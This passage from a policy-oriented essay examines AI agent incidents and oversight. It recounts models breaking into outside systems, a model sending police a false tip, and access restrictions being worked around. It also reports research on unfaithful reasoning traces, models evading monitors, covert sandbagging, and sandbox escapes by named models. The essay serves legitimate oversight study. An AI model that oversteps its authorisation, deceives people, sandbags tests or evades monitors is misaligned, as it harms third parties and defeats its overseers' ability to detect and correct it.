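Under the second rule, uncertainty should be enough to pause a run, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. This makes the monitor more like a checkpoint, although the agent can still act for up to an hour if both half-hour targets are only just met. By late October the system had several stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation,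 with people responding at the end.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic found that it had held the evidence for months.

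Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the search missed a set that should have been included. Staff found that set only when they were assembling files for an outside reader, METR, in August. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. The transcripts were about seven months old by then, so a policy of deleting transcripts after six months would have destroyed the record.

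Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In October the company reported a further set of unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

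- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

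In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it landed on a page about the murder. It used the tip form to claim that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

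The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A developer's judgment that the impact was minimal is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to tell the people affected.

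Anthropic could later quote the tip word for word, so it had a record, but it had no routine for reading the ordinary action log. A daily list of every form the agents had submitted, sorted by website, would probably have been enough to find the tip without any insight into the model's reasoning, because a police tip line stands out.

Anderson (2026) describes another case in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, in which a model submitted forms to a second government website "instead of stopping before submission". An instruction to stop works only if the model follows it. A checkpoint would hold the form in the surrounding software, whatever the model did.

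Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would be well suited to the break-ins, but it might not have caught the false tip, since the agent was allowed on the web and was only filling in a form.

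### What it costs to read the records

Reading transcripts is much harder than recording them, so these incidents don't show that the companies were merely careless. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, though that also covered analysis of the message board. At that rate, studying Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost more than $140 billion. Most of them are no doubt far shorter and simpler, but nobody could examine them all so closely. The only practical approach is a cheap first scan that selects a few for careful reading, and Anthropic's missed incident shows that the selection can go wrong.

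Most readers of these records will also have to be AI models. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts and summarise what it found. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The team saw no sign that the model lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also judged that they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without it.

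A legal duty to keep records would therefore leave out the more demanding part of the work, which is reading them. The law would also need rules for review, such as which actions somebody must check, how soon, and what happens when an alert goes unanswered. Restricting an agent's powers would reduce the amount to review, since an agent that cannot submit forms creates no submissions to check.

### Missing, unread or unblocked?

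In the last, simpler case, a coding agent deleted the live production database that a company's business ran on in April 2026. An accident like that is easy to notice without searching millions of transcripts. As in the pump accident, a log can only help explain the damage afterwards. The useful protections are a checkpoint before the command runs and backups that the agent cannot delete.

| Incident | Was the record missing? | Was it unread? | Would an approval step have blocked the action? |
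|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, apart from small gaps and some falsified entries | Staff read several alerts but did not stop the agents for good. The traces went unread until afterwards. | Probably, if the reviewer saw the real commands and the agents could not go around it |
| Anthropic's January break-in | No | Yes, for about seven months | Only if it covered internet access that staff believed the agent did not have |
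| False police tip | No | Yes, apparently for about two months | Yes, if it covered every form submission |
| Database deletion | Not the deciding factor | Not the deciding factor | Yes, if the agent had no other way to delete the data |

A missing record was not the main failure in any of these cases. That is partly because an incident that left no record is unlikely to appear in a company's report. The developers also kept unusually full records, while a small business running an agent might have had none to check. So the table is weak evidence against requiring logs, but much stronger evidence that logs alone are not enough.

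The last column is more favourable to checkpoints, but each answer depends on someone having anticipated the action. Deleting a production database belongs on any list of irreversible actions. Submitting a form is a less obvious candidate, and Anthropic's instructions left it out, although they forbade purchases and new accounts. At Hugging Face and in Anthropic's January test, the agents went through connections that their developers thought were closed, so the developers would have had no reason to put a checkpoint there. For actions like these, a checkpoint has to cover whole classes of behaviour, such as any contact with an outside system, and not only the commands someone thought to list.

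## Does a reasoning trace show why an agent acted?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote down their reasons, but the investigators warned that these might not be the real ones. Anyone reading a legally required trace will face the same doubt.

Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the model's decision. A trace can be readable without being faithful, because it contains only the text the model writes, not the very large parallel calculation behind each word or part of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who followed the model's internal activity found that it partly relied on a learned shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying,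 as children learn to do. The model wrote this explanation on request, so it wasn't a reasoning trace, but a trace can misdescribe the model's calculation in the same way.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers instead test for particular ways a trace can fail.

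### How a readable trace can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three such failures.

The trace may justify a decision the model has already made. The pump scheduler could have decided to switch off Pump 3 as soon as it read the savings target, and then written arithmetic that led to that decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

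The model may also do computation that its trace does not describe. Each token it writes gives it another round of computation, so writing a trace could improve its answer even if the words are irrelevant.

Finally, the trace may carry hidden information. A model could encode it in its choice or order of words, so that a later step would pick it up but a human reader would not notice it.

No single test detects every way a reasoning trace can fail to show why an agent acted, so researchers use several. They plant a cue to look for justification after the fact, change the reasoning steps to see whether the agent's action depends on them, and reword the trace to look for hidden content.

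### Planting a cue

The cue test usually runs like this:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly without help.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read those traces, usually with a second model as the judge, and count how many acknowledge the hint's influence.

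Suppose researchers ask 100 questions and the hint changes 40 answers. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The calculation excludes the other 60 questions because the hint had no visible effect on their answers. Including them would lower the rate to 10% by counting their traces as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

The 25% figure is uncertain. On a multiple-choice test, some answers change by chance. If 8 of the 40 answers would have changed without the hint, and none of those 8 traces mentions it, the real rate is 10 out of 32, or 31%. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions to make chance matches rarer. The judge also makes mistakes. In one study, the judging model agreed with the researchers' labels only 80% of the time. If a judge mislabeled 20% of the traces that mention the hint and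 20% of those that don't, it would count about 10 mentions among 40 traces even if only 3 contained one.

Turpin and colleagues made the cue test well known in 2023. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team always put the correct multiple-choice option in the prompt in the same position, for instance B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a suite of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

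Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Barez and colleagues report that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the same study covered six kinds of hint and found disclosure in "well under 20%" of cases. The two summaries probably differ because they average over the hints differently. In a separate experiment by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. The acknowledgement rate therefore depends heavily on the hint and is not a fixed property of a model.

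A trace that doesn't mention a hint is also hard to interpret. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being false, because any short text has to leave things out. When they ran the cue test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then generated many traces for each question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

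This is a fair criticism of the cue test, but it helps an investigator less than it might seem to. If the attempts were independent, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about nine times out of ten. The water utility has only one trace from Tuesday afternoon, and if that trace left out the deciding factor, it would mislead the utility about as badly as a false one.

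### Changing the steps

A more direct approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one test, researchers cut each reasoning trace short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the last five probably did not produce it. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning probably had no effect on the answer.

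The researchers then inserted mistakes into the traces. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using the trace.

To test whether the extra computing time alone was helping, they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. Accuracy did not improve, which is evidence against the idea that a trace helps only by giving the model more time for hidden computation. The result may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models trained to use meaningless filler did solve more problems with it.

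Reliance varied with difficulty. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, and on addition problems all the models relied less on their written steps when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes later work that attributes the difference to training and the problem's difficulty rather than to size. On either account, a trace is least trustworthy when a capable model makes an easy decision. The pump scheduler's main calculation was $4,500 minus $3,420, which a modern model can do without writing out any steps.

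In these tests, an unchanged answer does not prove that a deleted step played no part, because models often have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the fact.

An investigator can sometimes find a gap in a trace without running any tests, by checking the arithmetic in the stored record line by line. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Whatever corrected the figure is missing from the text.

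### Rewording the trace

If a model hides information in the phrasing of its trace, paraphrasing the trace should destroy that information and make the answers worse. Lanham and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the early part of each trace without seeing the question, so that it could not add hints. The original model then continued from the paraphrase. Its accuracy hardly changed on almost all of the tasks, so the phrasing probably carried nothing important.

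That result is reassuring only about one model from 2023, which had no reason to hide anything. Paraphrasing also doesn't remove information hidden in some features of the text, such as the order of the points. After an incident, the test can show investigators that a model tends to hide content, but they can't use it to decode a stored trace.

### Does an explanation help predict the model?

The cue test has become less useful as models have improved. If a better model follows the hint on 4 questions instead of 40, the acknowledgement rate is based on only four traces. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

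Their own test measures whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a good explanation should. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model sees that decision and a new patient who differs in one or two ways, then predicts what the first model will decide for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the second model is right 70 times out of 100 without the explanation and 79 times with it, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 errors, for a score of 30%.

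Across 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped the predicting models, but between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so an investigator with only the first answer would have recorded a principle that the model did not follow.

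Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes cases, at about 43%. Mayne and colleagues mainly tested self-explanations the models gave with their answers, but reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces. The tasks were simple yes-or-no classifications, with no obvious incentive for the models to mislead anyone. The researchers caution that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

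Developers have begun to publish their own figures. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The audits keep finding some unfaithful thinking, though less in the more powerful models. But OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports signs of lower faithfulness than an earlier model in some situations. The companies define and measure faithfulness differently, so these results can't be used to determine whose traces are more reliable. None of the three leading developers reports tests covering all the ways a trace can fail.

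### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace does not show why an agent acted, at least without further checks. They say an explanation must be sound, include the factors that actually caused the decision, and be reasonably complete, and that traces often fail all three tests. They worry most about people who act on a trace. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If the trace reads "no obstacles ahead", the engineers will look for the wrong fault. Of 27 recent papers they found on reasoning traces in autonomous systems, 17 treated the trace as a way of interpreting the model.

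*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defends the use of traces without claiming that they are complete. Its argument is based on how most language models are built. Within a single round of computing, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To use a late result as the starting point for further work, the model has to write it down and read it back. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to.

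METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this. The researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were plain and others had to be worked out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decode without writing out their reasoning, the researchers found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue.

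That result depends on a generous standard, which requires only that the trace include the steps of the calculation. If the clue were "7 + 8 × 2", a trace would pass if the model multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, even if it said the numbers came from a dream. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to openly acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The traces were therefore good evidence of what the models had worked out, but much poorer evidence of the source they had used.

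METR also built a detector that read the traces without seeing the clues. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. If 10 traces in 10,000 contained misconduct and the detector was equally accurate on them, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 380 that contained none. Someone would have to investigate all 390 or so alarms, because an alarm alone would not establish misconduct.

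Emmons and colleagues add that traces on hard problems are at least easy to follow. They scored traces from five models on difficult tests, counting only those with correct answers. The traces earned more than 97% of the available marks for readability and more than 95% for containing the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers keep these scores separate from faithfulness because a trace could score full marks without showing how the model reached its answer.

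The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces alongside other checks, and Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin's experiments refuted a rather naive picture, in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. For an investigator, the main question is whether the action needed written reasoning. The agents that broke into another company's servers had to plan at length, and their traces were full of that planning, whereas switching off a pump takes one command. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect that some will not as agents take over more high-stakes work. Newer models can also do more tasks without written reasoning.

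### Captured transcripts and self-explanations

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) call an agent's explanation of itself a "post-hoc mirage". The process that produced the action also produces the explanation, so the explanation is not independent evidence about the action. They want policymakers to rely only on records made by the surrounding software at the time of the action for ground truth. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires measures that help deployers interpret the output of high-risk systems, and they argue that a company that met this requirement by asking the agent to explain itself would defeat the requirement's purpose.

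The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Two of its three authors also work for Redpanda, a company that builds data infrastructure for agents. Still, the recommendation is mostly right, because an agent's explanation of something it did days earlier can be wrong without the text showing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. One problem is that asking a model to explain itself can make it perform worse on the task.

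Mayne and colleagues' results are the best evidence against a complete ban, since self-explanations did help with prediction. But the researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%. The gap was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family. The models' own explanations seem to convey some self-knowledge, but explanations from another model provided most of the benefit. An investigator can therefore use an agent's account of itself as something close to a well-informed guess, but it should not count as compliance with a duty to keep records.

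Lasser-Chere and colleagues' rule also leaves a difficulty unresolved. The model still writes the reasoning in a captured transcript. Capturing it proves that the text existed at 14:04 on Tuesday and that nobody composed it after the water went off. This is an advantage over a self-explanation, but it does not show that the text is true.

### What an investigator can conclude

In the pump case, the trace contains the sentence "Pump 1 is out on Thursday for a new bearing, but demand is low, so Pump 2 should cope alone." The first half is strong evidence that the model received the maintenance schedule, because it could hardly have guessed the day and the part. The investigator can confirm this in the saved prompt. The tests above give grounds to doubt the reason stated in the second half.

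An investigator can test a stated reason, though, by reversing the cue test: she removes the reason from the prompt and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. Suppose the utility has kept the whole prompt and the provider still offers the same model. She runs the prompt 100 times, and the agent proposes switching off Pump 3 in 80 of the runs. Without the forecast of low demand, it does so in 79 of 100. She then restores the forecast and removes the line about 94 idle days, and the count falls to 30. The agent was evidently proposing the switch-off mainly because of the idle record. The forecast, which the trace gives as the reason for accepting the risk, made almost no difference, so a rule requiring agents to check demand before switching off a standby pump would not have helped.

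Rerunning the model shows how it tends to behave with that prompt, which is not quite the same as showing what happened in Tuesday's run. A rerun is also impossible if the utility stored only the trace or the provider has retired the model. A duty to keep reasoning traces should therefore also cover the full prompt and the exact model version.

| What the investigator wants to show | What the trace alone is worth | What would strengthen it |
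|---|---|---|
| The agent had a particular fact | Strong, if the detail is too specific to guess | The same fact in the saved prompt |
| The agent considered an option or a risk | Strong, if it appears in the text | Little more is needed |
| The agent carried out its plan | None | The action log |
| A stated reason drove the decision | Weak | Repeated runs with that reason removed |
| The agent had a particular motive | A lead | Repeated runs, and its behaviour in other cases |
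| Nothing else influenced the decision | None | No available test can fully establish this |

A clean trace does not prove that nothing was wrong. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not require thinking aloud, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. A good outcome does not show that the trace is faithful either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. An operator has a lot to explain if an agent's trace contains the words "the user did not authorise this", but even if those words are missing, the operator still has to show from the permissions and the log that somebody authorised the action.

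## Can a rule keep reasoning readable?

An investigator can test a model's reason for an action only if the model wrote it down in words she can follow, and nothing guarantees that later models will. A law could require the water utility to store the pump scheduler's trace, but if the model switched off Pump 3 without writing anything first, the utility would comply by storing an empty file. A duty to show reasoning therefore achieves little unless developers keep building models that reason in readable text, and a rule requiring that is much harder to write than a rule about storage.

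### Why models have reasoned in text

Korbak and colleagues argue that language models write out long calculations mainly because one pass through the network allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can do one step. The model can then do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to produce a token, so a problem of 1,000 steps that each depend on the last needs at least ten passes, with written results in between. Real layers do many things at once, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the limit on sequential steps is real. Researchers call the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps its opaque serial depth.

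The way developers trained these models has also helped. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company rewarded its reasoning models for their results and tried not to supervise the reasoning that led to them. This training doesn't directly reward a model for making its trace look innocent. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the raw reasoning from customers mainly to protect it from pressure to look innocent, and secondarily to keep rivals from copying the model.

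If the law required developers to show every customer the raw reasoning trace, developers would have a commercial reason to train models to produce tidy, inoffensive traces, which would be worse evidence. A rule that reserved raw traces for investigators would create much less of this pressure.

### What is weakening the traces

The most basic change is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this with competition mathematics problems that a model must answer immediately. It estimates a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives AISI's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, AISI's estimates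 were about 40 minutes for Astra and about 6 for the best model it had tested before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Mathematics is also a different skill from running a pumping station. But many operational decisions take a person far less than half an hour, so a model like Astra might make them without leaving a written record of its reasoning.

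Ordinary progress seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity, which means it better predicts text it has not seen. Every developer tries to lower perplexity because doing so makes a model better at nearly everything, so a law against it would stop developers from improving their models.

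Developers can also build a "looped" model, which passes its calculation through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the 100-layer network in the example looped eight times, it could do 800 steps in a row instead of 100, so it would need to write things down much less often. Some research models reason in internal states that never become words. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading commercial model that reasons this way, but they point out that competitors have a reason to try, because removing the need for text could make models faster and more capable. Press reports said that Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

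Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can become harder to understand. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models' reasoning. It also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later stages of a long task, where agents do most of their work. In one recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and an investigator who needs such interpretations has to trust whoever wrote them.

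Finally, models are getting better at controlling what their traces contain. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in only 2.7% of its traces, although it followed similar rules in 61.9% of its final answers. The low rate in traces was reassuring, because a model that cannot avoid a single word in its reasoning is unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of it.

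The earlier study's results stopped being reassuring about six months later, when OpenAI ran the same kind of test on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own version of the test, the figures were 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. Models still have much less control over long stretches of reasoning. The earlier study had found that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, made models worse at controlling their traces. But Astra's control increased during that training, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

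Davies and Bearman treat a model's ability to control its trace as a likely precondition for deliberate concealment, which is a good reason to track it. Having the ability does not prove that a model uses it to deceive anyone.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from an agent's actions and reasoning whether it is misbehaving. It is a more practical property than faithfulness, because a trace can misdescribe much of a model's calculation and still give a bad plan away. The most widely used tests come from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. The tests are of three kinds:

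- **Intervention:** as in the cue test, the researchers add something to the task, and the monitor has to tell whether it changed the model's answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a problem that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the researchers can establish independently whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

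The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs. One that decides by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so a useful monitor has to score higher than that.

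As with METR's detector, most alarms can still be false when misconduct is rare, even if the score is good. A regulator who required a score of at least 0.7 would need to know how common the misconduct was before concluding that the alarms were reliable enough to act on.

Guan and colleagues gave a monitor the actions, the reasoning, or both from the same run. Comparing how well the monitor did with both and with the actions alone shows how much the trace adds. This comparison matters most for a legal duty to keep traces, because there would be little reason to require them for monitoring if the action log worked just as well. The researchers found that monitors did better with the reasoning alone than with the actions alone, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

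They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model of similar ability, but it uses more computing power. If the larger model costs 10 cents a task and the smaller one costs 15, a water utility running 1,000 tasks a month would pay an extra $50 to use the smaller one and hardly notice. A company running 100 million tasks a month would pay an extra $5 million.

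In April 2026 the team released most of its datasets and the code for the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can therefore repeat many of the tests, but only on models whose raw traces they can read.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in how monitorable its reasoning was. OpenAI's evidence comes from two situations, one in which testers encouraged the model to hide things and one in which nobody did.

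In the ordinary tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse. The main cause was that Astra wrote less and more often produced an empty or nearly empty trace. Most of the gap disappeared where both models wrote at length, but it persisted in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those tests, information planted by the testers changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a seemingly unrelated reason.

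Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Astra's final answers were sometimes more open about what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. But in one group of tests, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding violations, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them.

When the testers told Astra to avoid detection, it evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. Letting monitors see the actions as well helped a great deal. In a sabotage test inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor that saw the whole run missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes kept an incident below the priority that pages the security team. Astra also tended to write less reasoning when the testers told it that a monitor was reading, even without an instruction to hide.

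Monitoring worked worst on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. On questions about dangerous knowledge, a reasoning-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose while trying to escape detection, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production system, which sees the whole run, caught almost none of this behaviour in either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

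Astra apparently still cannot hide long reasoning inside text about something else. OpenAI gave it side problems that were too hard to solve without written reasoning, and a monitor that saw the whole run always detected when it was working on them. The danger is therefore greatest for misconduct that takes little reasoning, and Astra can do more with little reasoning than earlier models could.

### What AISI found in December

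Later work by UK AISI suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated, although AISI had warned of such a decline in May.

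An AISI experiment tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

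OpenAI found that Astra's actions had become easier to judge, while AISI found that recent models get past action-only monitors more often. These results do not contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and AISI's highest figure is for an Anthropic model. Given both results, a regulator cannot assume that good action logs will make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

In another test, AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in real use without being told to.

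Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than an earlier version. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but found its reasoning legible and informative. It also found that Argon had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the traces were the same length. These companies use different tests, so nobody can rank them. If the differences are real, a steep decline may depend partly on developers' choices, which a rule could influence.

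### Was it reasonable to release Astra?

OpenAI's defence is that Astra behaves better than Sol, the model it replaced. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement, reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra never did. On 54,218 tasks from the company's internal coding work, a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A rule that blocked Astra because its reasoning was hard to read might have left customers with Sol, whose reasoning is easier to read but which is more likely to need monitoring.

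This defence relies on good behaviour in tests, which is poor evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the coding runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI tried to correct for this by comparing only the runs in which neither model mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But this correction depends on the traces, which OpenAI is arguing it can rely on less. It works only if the model writes its suspicions down, and Astra writes down less than Sol.

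AISI's tests of Astra also complicate the perfect score. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed in its trace what it was allowed to do, and often went ahead anyway. So Astra's traces still contained useful warnings, even though the model had become harder to monitor.

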